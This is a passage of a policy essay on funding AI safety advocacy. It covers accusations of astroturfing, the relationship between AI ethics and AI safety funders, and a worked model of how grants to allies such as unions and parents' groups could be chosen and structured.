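Coefficient Giving answered Sacks's first accusation by saying that AI could do enormous good as well as harm, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded to AFP that the movement needed to explain itself better, because its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He also said that for many years the movement had given much more money to global health than to AI (eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)).

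Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups promote the story of a bought campaign for their own reasons. He accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. His argument is a reason to doubt the accusers' motives, but it doesn't answer questions about who funded a particular ally.

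Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control, thinks grassroots campaigning has received too little money compared with other AI safety work (*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, 2026). This is some evidence against the idea that the movement is fake and lavishly funded, but Gates was asking for donations and so had a reason to describe the campaigns as short of money.

Some critics complain instead that effective altruism has become too close to the AI companies, as Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. This may be a bigger problem for a union than Sacks's criticism. Few of its members will care whether a White House adviser calls their funder a doomer, but many would object if the money came from a company whose software might replace them.

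### Humans First

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, which recruited organisers from both left and right, of being a fake grassroots movement. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, incorporated Humans First, and that the center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Humans First website does not name its founders, and its early Instagram posts showed mostly staff of organisations close to effective altruism.

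If these details are right, Humans First began among AI safety professionals and could have been more open about it. But The Dossier identifies no grant from Coefficient Giving or any other AI safety funder to Humans First itself, and a grant to someone's employer isn't a grant to everything that person starts. The article also calls the group a "censorship vehicle" but cites no Humans First proposal to restrict speech.

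The Dossier accepts that Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, may hold their views sincerely. It says, "The coalition's architects didn't build these views. They harvested them." Harvesting is a fair description of what a funder does when it chooses among five parents' groups. A legislator might reasonably ask how many conservatives the organisers approached and what the others said, but she would have no reason to think the two signatories were lying.

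The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, avoids part of this problem. Its homepage lists Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as a co-founder, so an opponent can't claim to have uncovered the coalition's connection to the institute.

### Can a grant discredit other people's support?

Anton Leicht thinks the damage can spread to people who never took any money. He argues that a senator who gets 5,000 calls about AI values them mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, not for the callers' own votes. If an advocacy group recruited and coached the callers, she learns much less from them about everyone else.

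Leicht applies this to the 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks senators believed the opposition was genuine and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, the supporters could have attributed the opposition to those donors. Groups such as PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, but in his view they escaped notice because Bannon's campaign was much bigger.

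In the earlier calculation, suppose ten groups endorse a bill, and a newspaper reports that a funder pays two of them to endorse everything but doesn't name them. A legislator now has to treat each group as 20 percent likely to be one of the two, so each endorsement taken alone is worth 70 percent instead of 80. The eight independent groups lose credibility too. If the newspaper names the two, the other eight go back to 80 percent. On this reasoning, a funder that publishes its grants protects the groups it doesn't fund as well as those it does.

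Since Leicht wrote in 2025, AI safety groups have done much of what he warned against, and the attacks he predicted have come. Yet public concern seems to have grown while officials were attacking effective altruism. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Forlini 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The bills before Congress also became stronger over the same months. So the attacks haven't discredited public support in general, though they may have given Republican legislators who were already reluctant an excuse to ignore it.

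### Does it matter when people find out?

Leicht reports that senior Trump officials watch AI safety funders' grants and readily dismiss advice they can connect to a major funder. Those officials oppose most regulation anyway, so it's hard to know whether the money changed their minds. Undecided legislators' reactions would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on how they treat a union or parents' group with foundation money.

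In an experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), Americans who saw an outside group's attack advertisement thought better of the candidate under attack if they also saw information about the group's donors. In another experiment, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, but that naming the donors reduced the advantage. Pfau and colleagues (2007) studied campaigns that companies ran through front groups with misleading names. The campaigns could sway people while the company stayed hidden, but backfired on the company once its role was exposed.

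Voters therefore seem to discount a message when they learn who paid for it. But a union that has represented its members for 80 years has a reputation of its own, unlike an unknown group with a pleasant name, so disclosing a grant would probably hurt its credibility less.

Learning about the money later is probably worse, because people then also know that somebody hid it. Suppose a legislator who knows about a grant from the start sees a 10 percent chance that the group would endorse anything, while one who later reads about the same grant in a newspaper sees a 50 percent chance. The endorsement is worth 75 percent to the first and 60 percent to the second.

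Late exposure of funding sometimes does no harm to the campaign itself. The controversy over the Ploughshares Fund's grants, for example, came too late to affect the Iran vote. But AI safety funders expect to need the same allies for many votes, so a funder who keeps quiet about its grants risks losing later support, because an ally who feels deceived is unlikely to help again.

Early disclosure also loses some support. Golin turned the coalition down because he learned of OpenAI's involvement beforehand, and some unions would refuse an AI safety funder's money or stay out of a coalition it paid for. If OpenAI's emails had named the company, its coalition would have started with fewer than 14 members but probably avoided the two resignations.

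## Can AI ethics funders and AI safety funders work together?

When an AI safety funder approaches a union or a civil rights group, another foundation will often be funding it already. These foundations mostly care about present harms, and some groups that share their outlook think catastrophic risk already gets too much money and attention.

### The money behind AI ethics

Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, launched in October 2025. Its ten founders are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They want to support work on democracy, education, culture, labor and security. The MacArthur Foundation's examples for security are driverless cars and automated lending decisions, which are very different from an AI system escaping human control.

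Each foundation makes its own grants, and a shared fund makes others. The shared fund's first round, in May 2026, gave $8 million to 12 organisations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten got $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labor, climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which lobbies on civil liberties. The other $3 million went to a project led by the research group Data & Society to hold discussions in public libraries about how communities could have a say over AI.

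The remaining $10 million is for an open call. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $75,000 to $1 million, for up to three years, to projects led by workers, teachers, students or artists. Humanity AI will pay upfront where it can, so a small group could promise an organiser more than a year's work, which is hard to do with the Future of Life Institute's year-by-year payments. But the lead applicant has to be a charity, and American tax law doesn't class unions as charities, so a union would have to apply through a charitable arm or a partner. Humanity AI (2026) set an application deadline of October 21, so it is too early to judge the results.

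In Europe, several foundations pool money for similar work through the European AI & Society Fund.

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025. Other funders also support AI ethics, but people in the field have some reason to feel outspent.

### What the two sides hold against each other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Several AI ethics researchers attacked it for focusing on speculative dangers when the industry was already hurting people. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected the complaints each side makes about the other, but stressed that many people fit neither stereotype.

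Some ethics researchers say that the people who worry about extinction are mostly well-off white men, who are unlikely to be affected by any other AI harm. They also remember that companies punished employees for raising concerns about bias and later invested in safety. People in AI safety complain that their critics call them alarmists or compare them to a religion instead of answering their arguments. They also worry that working only on present harms will achieve little if a much larger disaster is coming.

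AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, makes a more careful case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). The organisation says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to how longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, compare those risks with everything else. Suppose an action lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. On average the action saves 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today, so no present injustice can outweigh it. But the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out rights.

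Loi and colleagues also think that fear of superintelligence benefits AI companies. In their view, the companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control and kills everyone, in which case profits no longer matter. The companies can fund safety research while avoiding responsibility for discrimination and for their water and energy use. They conclude that real dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate, because "one framework is designed to override the other."

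The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered from the safety side in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI posed risks today, he asks why we shouldn't care about both. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Critics who dismiss extinction as speculative would therefore also need to show that it is very improbable.

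Many people in AI safety can make their case without multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations, a method that AlgorithmWatch rightly says can justify almost anything. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 400 million, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. The dispute is then mostly about whether 5 percent is a sensible figure, and Bristow and colleagues also think that different estimates of this risk are one of the main causes of the quarrel.

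The charge about the companies' interests was more plausible in 2023, when several of their chief executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. AI investors and executives now spend heavily to fight regulation, which weakens the charge.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. Dropping that line might lead to better research, but a foundation with a fixed budget would still have to choose what to fund.

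### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that extinction stories draw attention away from present harms has been tested, at least on the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

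The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second figure could easily be chance. People in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

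In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests about three would appear to succeed by luck at the usual 5 percent threshold. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

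*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, overstates the study's findings by treating them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." The experiments show that a few headlines don't make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They don't test whether senators and foundations give their limited time and money to catastrophe instead of discrimination, which is much of what ethics groups are complaining about.

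Safety groups may benefit from stories about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement, and that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. An AI safety funder could take this as a reason to support the groups that know those subjects best, though people who worry about jobs won't necessarily support testing dangerous models.

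### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two sides well before ChatGPT. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that each side had practical reasons to take the other's work seriously. Policies and working relationships built around today's problems could shape how governments handle more powerful systems later, and people working on present harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

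AlgorithmWatch's paper similarly suggests that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. If that is right, some ethics work is also safety work, though the argument depends on several causal steps whose strength nobody has measured.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed a more exact method from constitutional law, the *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Stix and Maas recommend it when the deeper disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Governments with very different philosophies used this method to agree on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the Advocacy Coalition Framework's terms, partners can keep different deep core beliefs as long as they want the same rule.

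Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements: military AI, disinformation, AI systems that manipulate people's choices, and when researchers should hold back work that others could misuse. Campaigners from both sides had already worked together on military AI for years. A limit on manipulation could protect today's consumers from hidden persuasion and stop a future government from permanently fixing its values in place.

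They support the proposal with historical examples. Scientists opposed to missile defence kept to an agreed set of policy goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting it. A public feud among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s, by contrast, may have reduced their influence over policy. A few chosen examples can't show that unity caused these outcomes, especially since both superpowers had their own reasons to want the treaty.

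Stix and Maas's warnings about their own approach have held up better than the history they cite. They warned that partners who never discuss their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. The allies who defeated the 2025 moratorium had this problem a year later, when they had no shared view of what would be a fair trade for limiting state laws. Stix and Maas also feared that partners would settle for vague principles that bind nobody, like some of those in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

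Some effective altruists have called for a much closer alliance. They think both kinds of harm come from the power of a few companies to make decisions for everyone else. In their view, the remedy is to slow these companies down and make them answer to the public, whether AI is an overrated text generator or close to superintelligence. Members of such an alliance would campaign together, while Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Stix and Maas mostly had researchers and policy specialists in mind.

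This argument works well for audits, liability and whistleblower protection, but badly for open models, whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or change it. If concentrated power is the problem, publishing the weights looks like part of the solution, and Humanity AI's open call gives priority to projects that use open models. But many AI safety specialists fear open models, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Strict licensing, by contrast, might make AI safer but leave it in the hands of the biggest companies. Two funders who agree that AI companies have too much power could therefore support opposite sides of the same bill.

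### From exchanging information to pooling money

*Exchanging information* is the easiest way to coordinate. Funders can tell each other which groups they are considering, what they have learned about them and which bills they expect to matter. The best recent example is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched on September 15, 2026, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, which is one of Humanity AI's ten founders. The other members are the Canadian research institute Mila, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded.

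A funder from each side therefore now has a regular reason to talk to the other. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's homepage lists five areas of work: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", cooperating with countries other than the United States and China, testing campaign messages, and creating demand for better products. Joint grantmaking is not among them. The coalition is less than three months old, and the word "open" could cause disagreement if members ever have to decide which models companies should be allowed to publish.

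*Dividing the field* means that each side pays for what it knows best. This already happens without an agreement, since ethics funders support most of the work on labor and discrimination while safety funders pay for research on controlling AI. Neither has to learn the other's subject, but without an agreement, nobody knows what has been left out, and both may pay for the same thing. In journalism, for example, Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help reporters cover AI, and a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). There may be room for both, but the two funders would want to compare lists of newsrooms.

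*Funding the same grantee* is rarer. Humanity AI's first 12 recipients don't seem to overlap with the Future of Life Institute's 14 outreach projects. The best example may be Encode, a youth-led group supported by both AI safety funders and foundations with other priorities. It began in 2020 with a campaign against using algorithms to decide who could leave jail before trial, a typical AI ethics cause, and later took up catastrophic risk. Encode changed its mind about the federal bill in 2026, which suggests that mixed funding didn't tie it to a fixed position, though we can't know what it would have done with only one kind of donor.

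The Economic Security Project, a Future of Life Institute grantee, comes close to being another example. It signed a joint statement on AI published by the AI Now Institute, alongside several Humanity AI grantees and consumer and civil rights groups. The campaign group Ekō signed both that statement and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. These signatures identify organisations that are comfortable in both the AI ethics and AI safety camps, though they aren't evidence of shared funding.

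A second funder can make a small group more independent. The child-safety group in the earlier example would lose 44 percent of its budget if its only AI funder left. If an ethics funder and a safety funder each gave half of that money, the group would lose 22 percent if one of them left, and neither funder could end its AI work by leaving. The group's director would have to write two sets of reports, though, and might have to explain to one funder why she supported the other's bill.

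*Pooling money* requires the most from funders, because each has to let a joint committee decide how its money is spent. Even like-minded foundations can be reluctant to do this. Humanity AI's shared fund had announced $18 million by May 2026, less than 4 percent of the $500 million, so most of the rest will probably go through the ten foundations' separate programmes. Donors who disagree about extinction risk are unlikely to pool more. Humanity AI invites other funders to join, but an AI safety funder that joined would have to accept its choice of subjects and its preference for open models.

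The Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of Humanity AI's founders, funded the Coalition for Public Safety together with Koch Industries, a less likely partner than AI safety funders. AI ethics and AI safety funders could create a similar fund limited to something they both want, such as legal help for whistleblowers, without having to agree about superintelligence.

Some ethics groups would object to any of these arrangements except exchanging information. Loi and colleagues describe a "general encroachment" of effective altruist ideas, staff and money into politics and philanthropy, and cite the European AI & Society Fund as one of the organisations that have tracked it. The fund is therefore unlikely to want effective altruists' money in its pool.

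### Which groups still need safety money?

Ethics philanthropy funds some of these groups much better than others. Grants from AI safety funders would add little to the groups that ethics philanthropy already funds well.

| Group | Support from ethics funders | What a safety grant might add |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics groups | $500,000 each for several, from Humanity AI | Very little, except on a bill both sides want |
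| Unions and workers' groups | The open call, and Ford's $250,000 for the AFL-CIO's technology institute | Staff time for bills on dangerous models |
| Teachers, students and artists | The open call | Work outside schools and copyright |
| Child-safety and consumer groups | Not among the open call's subjects | Policy staff of any kind |
| Churches and conservative family groups | None among Humanity AI's first 12 recipients | Policy staff, and a hearing with Republicans |

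A parents' group could apply to Humanity AI's open call with a project about AI in schools, and some of the ten foundations may support consumer groups through their own programmes, since automated lending is one of their concerns. But religious and conservative groups have little reason to expect much from Humanity AI. They are also the allies who could do most to win Republican votes for a safety bill, so an AI safety funder would probably add more by funding them than by giving the AI Now Institute a second $500,000.

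Even where ethics funders are active, they give modest sums. At an average of $300,000 each, the open call would pay for 33 projects nationwide. It also rightly funds the applicants' own priorities, so a workers' coalition that wins a grant to fight warehouse surveillance won't use it to read a bill about biological weapons. A safety funder could pay for that work without duplicating what ethics funders already support.

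A safety funder's grant could also add less to a group's budget than the funder expects. Suppose a foundation plans to give a workers' group $300,000, then learns that a safety funder has given the group $200,000. If the foundation cuts its grant to $150,000 and gives the other $150,000 to a theatre company, the workers' group is only $50,000 better off, and three quarters of the safety funder's money has in effect gone to the theatre company. The two funders could avoid this by talking before either decides.

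AI companies' money is reaching community groups as well. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's largest nonprofit shareholder, announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The total is five times the size of Humanity AI's open call, and the grants average about $307,000. They are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products or any AI at all, according to *Supporting Communities* (2026). But the fund exists to explore how AI can help these organisations, and few of them are likely to spend the money lobbying for limits on AI companies. A charity that neither ethics nor safety funders have approached may well form its first views on AI while holding a grant from the OpenAI Foundation.

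## How could such grants be chosen and arranged?

Suppose an AI safety funder and a parents' group both want a law requiring companies to test their most powerful models. Whether a grant to the group is worthwhile depends on how much the group would improve the law's chances of passing, what it wants in return, and whether it would do the work without the grant. A simple model combines these three factors.

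| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the law to the funder | V |
| p | Chance that the law passes without the group | 0.2 |
| g | How much the group adds to that chance | 0.1 |
| d | Share of the law's value that the group's demands remove | 0.1 |
| a | Chance that the group would have acted unpaid | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the grant causes a scandal | 0.1 |
| K | Cost of the scandal | 0.05V |

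Without the group, the law is worth pV to the funder on average. With it, the law is worth (p + g)(1 − d)V. The difference is [g(1 − d) − pd]V, but the grant deserves credit for it only if the group would not have acted unpaid. After subtracting the expected cost of a scandal:

Gain from the grant = (1 − a)[g(1 − d) − pd]V − rK

With the invented figures, the group adds 0.07V. The funder had an even chance of getting that gain without the grant, so the grant is responsible for half of it, or 0.035V. Subtracting the expected loss from a scandal, 0.005V, leaves a gain of 0.03V. If the group's demands removed 40 percent of the law's value instead of 10 percent, the grant would cause a net loss of 0.015V, even though the law would be more likely to pass.

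If we ignore scandal, the grant breaks even when d equals g/(p + g), which is one third here. This limit depends heavily on how likely the law was to pass without the group's support. If the law had only a 5 percent chance, the funder could give up two thirds of the law's value to gain that support. If it had a 50 percent chance, the limit would be one sixth. A campaign to block a bad measure, such as the 2025 moratorium, has almost nothing to dilute.

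An increase of ten percentage points is a lot to expect from one group. Lorenz's results for Congress implied a gain of about 0.3 points from a new kind of supporter, and only at the committee stage. If g is only 0.003, the grant does more harm than good in expectation, even with no dilution, because the expected harm from a scandal exceeds the gain. A funder should be able to name the legislators it expects the group to persuade. It should also estimate a carefully, since most of the allies in the preemption fights acted without AI safety money. At a = 0.9, the original gain of 0.03V shrinks to 0.002V.

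### What the model leaves out

The ally may affect how long the law lasts. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains that Coefficient Giving multiplies a grant's yearly benefits by the number of years they last and the chance of success, then divides by the cost. Suppose a law would last four years and have a value of V, but the group's supporters would keep it in force for six. Even if their demands remove 40 percent of each year's value, the grant gains 0.03V, whereas it would lose 0.015V if the law lasted only four years.

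The grant may also affect later laws. A group that grows because of it might oppose a second bill that the funder wants. If that bill is also worth V, and the group's extra strength lowers its chance of passing by three percentage points, the expected loss cancels everything the grant gained on the first bill. The group could also help with the second bill.

The variables g and d are separate in the model, but they probably rise together, because a group that can deliver many votes has little reason to accept a bill that leaves out what it wants. However, d can also be negative. For example, whistleblower protection might make the testing rules work better, and if it added 10 percent to the law's value, the grant would gain 0.06V.

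All these numbers are guesses, and even experienced grantmakers revise theirs a lot. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) reports that, for a trial of a tuberculosis treatment, staff later cut their estimate of the chance of success from 40 to 30 percent and raised their estimate of the time saved from one year to three. Another grant, to improve tests for lead in paint, stayed above their threshold when they used a pessimistic value for any single input. The grant to the parents' group fails that test, since a pessimistic value for d alone turns the gain into a loss.

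Medical funders can look up how often trials succeed, but funders of policy work probably have no comparable figures. Coefficient Giving once asked several experts, including the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Steven Teles, whether anyone had measured the returns on a large number of philanthropic efforts to change policy. It concluded in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* that it was unlikely to find such research. An AI safety funder can still write down its predictions before making a grant and check them afterwards. Hickman reports that when Coefficient reviewed about 1,000 of its staff's predictions, events they had given about a 40 percent chance had happened about 35 percent of the time.

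### Beating the other uses of the money

A grant with a positive gain may still be a poor choice if the money could do more elsewhere. Suppose the same money would pay a team of AI safety lawyers who would raise the law's chance of passing by four percentage points without diluting it, and there is a 50 percent chance that another donor would have paid them. Funding the lawyers gains 0.02V. The parents' group is the better choice if its demands remove 10 percent of the law's value, but not if they remove 20 percent, because its grant then gains only 0.015V. With this alternative, the most dilution the funder should accept from the parents' group falls from 30 percent, the limit after allowing for scandal, to about 17 percent.

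The comparison should also include staff time. The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates spending billions on campaigning, estimates that AI safety has 30 to 60 grantmakers. It reports that Coefficient's technical safety team gave out $140 million in a year with three investigators, or about $47 million each. At that rate, an investigator who spent two weeks getting to know a union would give out about $2 million less in other grants. That figure is too high, since big grants don't take proportionally more work than small ones, but two weeks of an investigator's time could easily be worth more than a $300,000 grant.

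### What each arrangement protects

A funder can change several of the model's numbers by changing how it helps. Most of these arrangements can be combined.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without money | Both sides' reputations | Staff time, which a small ally may not have |
| Technical help | The ally's budget from dependence on a grant | The ally may rely on the funder's view of a bill |
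| Project grant | The funder's priority | The ally's freedom to change plans |
| General support | The ally's control of its own work | The funder may pay for demands it dislikes |
| Limit on one funder's share | The ally's survival if the funder leaves | Small groups can accept very little |
| Matching grant | A wider base of income | Time spent raising money |
| Published terms | The credibility of the ally's support | Some groups will refuse the money |
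| Right to disagree in public | The ally's independence | The funder may pay an opponent of its own bill |

*Cooperation without money* is a sensible first step because it also provides evidence about a. If a union sends someone to every hearing without a grant, a grant for attending hearings would add little. But cooperation needs a shared aim. Transformer reports a suggestion that people working on AI risk and AI ethics meet regularly until they find one, but adds that many doubt they could.

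*Technical help* matters most when a group is new to a subject. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation learned this from Tobacco Policy Change, a program whose grantees didn't need experience in tobacco work. In its last round, the program also let grantees take up a second health issue. A coalition in Kentucky chose indoor radon, a radioactive gas, and struggled because the field had no network of advisers like the one for tobacco, according to the foundation's *Leveraging Policy Advocacy Skills to Tackle the Nation’s Toughest Health Challenges* (2012), an interview with its adviser Marjorie Paloma. A parents' group facing a 269-page AI bill would have the same problem. A funder could pay for a lawyer and let the group choose which one, so that the advice doesn't always come from people close to the funder.

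Tobacco Policy Change also offers a compromise between paying for the funder's issue and paying for the ally's. In South Carolina, tobacco campaigners joined a conservation group worried about air pollution from the port of Charleston, and the two campaigned for clean air both indoors and outdoors. Similarly, an AI safety funder could pay a parents' group to work on both chatbots and model testing. Some tobacco grantees found that working on two issues stretched their staff too thin, so such a grant should probably pay for an extra person.

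The foundation also had to learn how to approach these groups. Its first round drew fewer applications than it had hoped from the communities that smoking harmed most. Its staff then visited five southern states in five days to ask about people's concerns, and asked about a dozen Native American leaders how it should work with tribes. An AI safety funder could consult union officials or pastors in the same way before writing its call for proposals. This would cost little and might prevent many badly designed grants.

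### Project grants, general support and tax law

AI safety funders usually prefer project grants for groups they don't know. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance set a higher standard for general support than for projects, and expected an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes. It also excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. A parents' group with a strong record on chatbots would have had little chance of general support, but might have won a project grant to study reporting rules for dangerous models.

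American tax law, however, favors general support over project grants for groups that lobby. A private foundation can't pay for lobbying, but it can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for that purpose (IRS's *General support grants to public charities*). Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation's grants for a project in a given year can't exceed the project's non-lobbying budget. If a parents' group plans a $400,000 campaign that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $300,000 and the group has to raise the rest elsewhere.

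Unions aren't public charities, so a foundation that pays one directly must take formal responsibility for how the union spends the money. Foundations also face a tax penalty on grants for purposes that aren't charitable, educational or similar, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, and a contract campaign probably wouldn't qualify. Private foundations will therefore find it difficult to give a union general support, and easier to fund a specific project or the union's charitable arm. Donors who give their own money and forgo the tax deduction have more freedom and can pay for lobbying directly.

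### Limits and matching

Coefficient Giving says many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group wants an even split between Coefficient's main partner, Good Ventures, and other donors, each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures give about one more. Coefficient calls this an implicit match and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches too.

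Relying on one funder can endanger a group even when that funder supplies less than half of its income, as it did for the child-safety group in the earlier example, which got 44 percent from one funder. Under a limit of one third, a group can accept half as much from a funder as it gets from everyone else. A group with $600,000 of other income could take $300,000, but one with $100,000 could take only $50,000, which might not pay for a single organiser. A funder could relax the limit for new groups and tighten it over several years.

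Allies with their own income, such as unions that live on dues, can meet such limits more easily than most AI safety groups because they don't need other donors to fund the rest of their budgets. Based on figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient may supply more than half of the AI safety field's money in 2026. If every grantee insisted on getting most of its money elsewhere, the field's other donors couldn't provide enough.

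Matching grants encourage groups to find that other income. In 2025, Tallinn's evaluators recommended about $9.7 million of their $34.3 million as matching pledges, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund hoped would make recipients more independent. Tobacco Policy Change spared the smallest groups by requiring a match only for grants above $50,000. Groups had to match those larger grants, which went up to $150,000, with an equal sum in cash (PHENND's *Tobacco Policy Change Grant*). The matching money also had to be unrestricted, so that a project's director could respond when a campaign changed.

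Matching money from another AI safety donor would be weak evidence that anyone else wanted the group. A funder could instead match only dues and small donations. If 800 parents gave $50 each and the funder added two dollars for every dollar raised, the group would have $120,000, a third of it from parents who could stop giving if they disliked what it did.

### Terms that let an ally say no

A grant's published terms could list the amount, the purpose, the dates and what the funder gets to see of the group's work before it is published. They could also allow the group to oppose bills the funder supports without losing its chance of renewal. Publishing these terms would make the group's endorsements more believable and let its members judge the deal.

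The promise means little if the group's funding runs out every December. Paying for two years upfront or guaranteeing a final payment would strengthen it. On a grant of $300,000 a year, six months' notice would cost the funder $150,000 after it had decided to leave, but would give the group's director time to find another donor. Breaking such a promise could also damage the funder's relationships. One campaigner says a fund cancelled a grant it had already committed, for political reasons it didn't explain. The recipient could have gone public but instead stopped dealing with the fund and people close to it.

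### Who should give the money

The same grant can help or hurt a group depending on who funds it. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from funders who fit their political and local context, so a conservative group does better with a recognisably conservative donor and a European group with a European one. It says some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI may not suit Good Ventures. Partly for this reason, it estimates that it can usually find opportunities for outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next AI safety grant. Coefficient has an interest in recruiting donors, so this estimate may be too high, but the argument about fit is convincing.

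It can also look deceptive in a new way. Coefficient advises more than 20 donors on AI safety. If a conservative businessman gives to a family group from a list that Coefficient drew up, a reporter may describe him as cover for Dustin Moskovitz, even if he made the decision himself. Naming the adviser along with the donor would make that story much less newsworthy.

Leicht wants many more separate donors and organisations, because opponents can easily campaign against a small cluster that shares funders and tactics. He cites a New York congressional primary in which a candidate who championed AI safety lost despite $19 million in supportive spending, partly because that spending attracted opposing money. He urges people who expect to get rich from AI shares to write down what they care about and promise money early, so that experienced political operatives have time to build organisations.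 Donors would have to give up some control, since good operatives won't take tactical orders from safety funders. Leicht is mainly concerned with political groups that already care about AI safety, but a wider range of donors would also make it easier to find one whom a church or union could accept.

A single funder can get some of this variety by letting other people choose. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses separate fairness and freedom panels, whose members strongly hold those values, to assess applications (*S-Process Tracks*). The freedom panel recommended $504,000 of the $516,000 that Encode received in 2025. In 2026 the fund added rounds for climate change and animal welfare, each with $2 million to $4 million and evaluators who know the subject. It could run a similar round for labor or family groups, with former union and parent organisers on the panel. Tallinn would still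 decide how far to defer to each evaluator, so he would keep control of the total.

Coefficient, however, may be heading toward funding new think tanks, which seems more likely than grants to established unions. Caleb Watney, whom it hired in July 2026 to oversee its American AI policy grants, praised "ambition and pluralism" but also said that many of the institutions needed for AI don't exist yet (Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026)).

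### Which groups to choose

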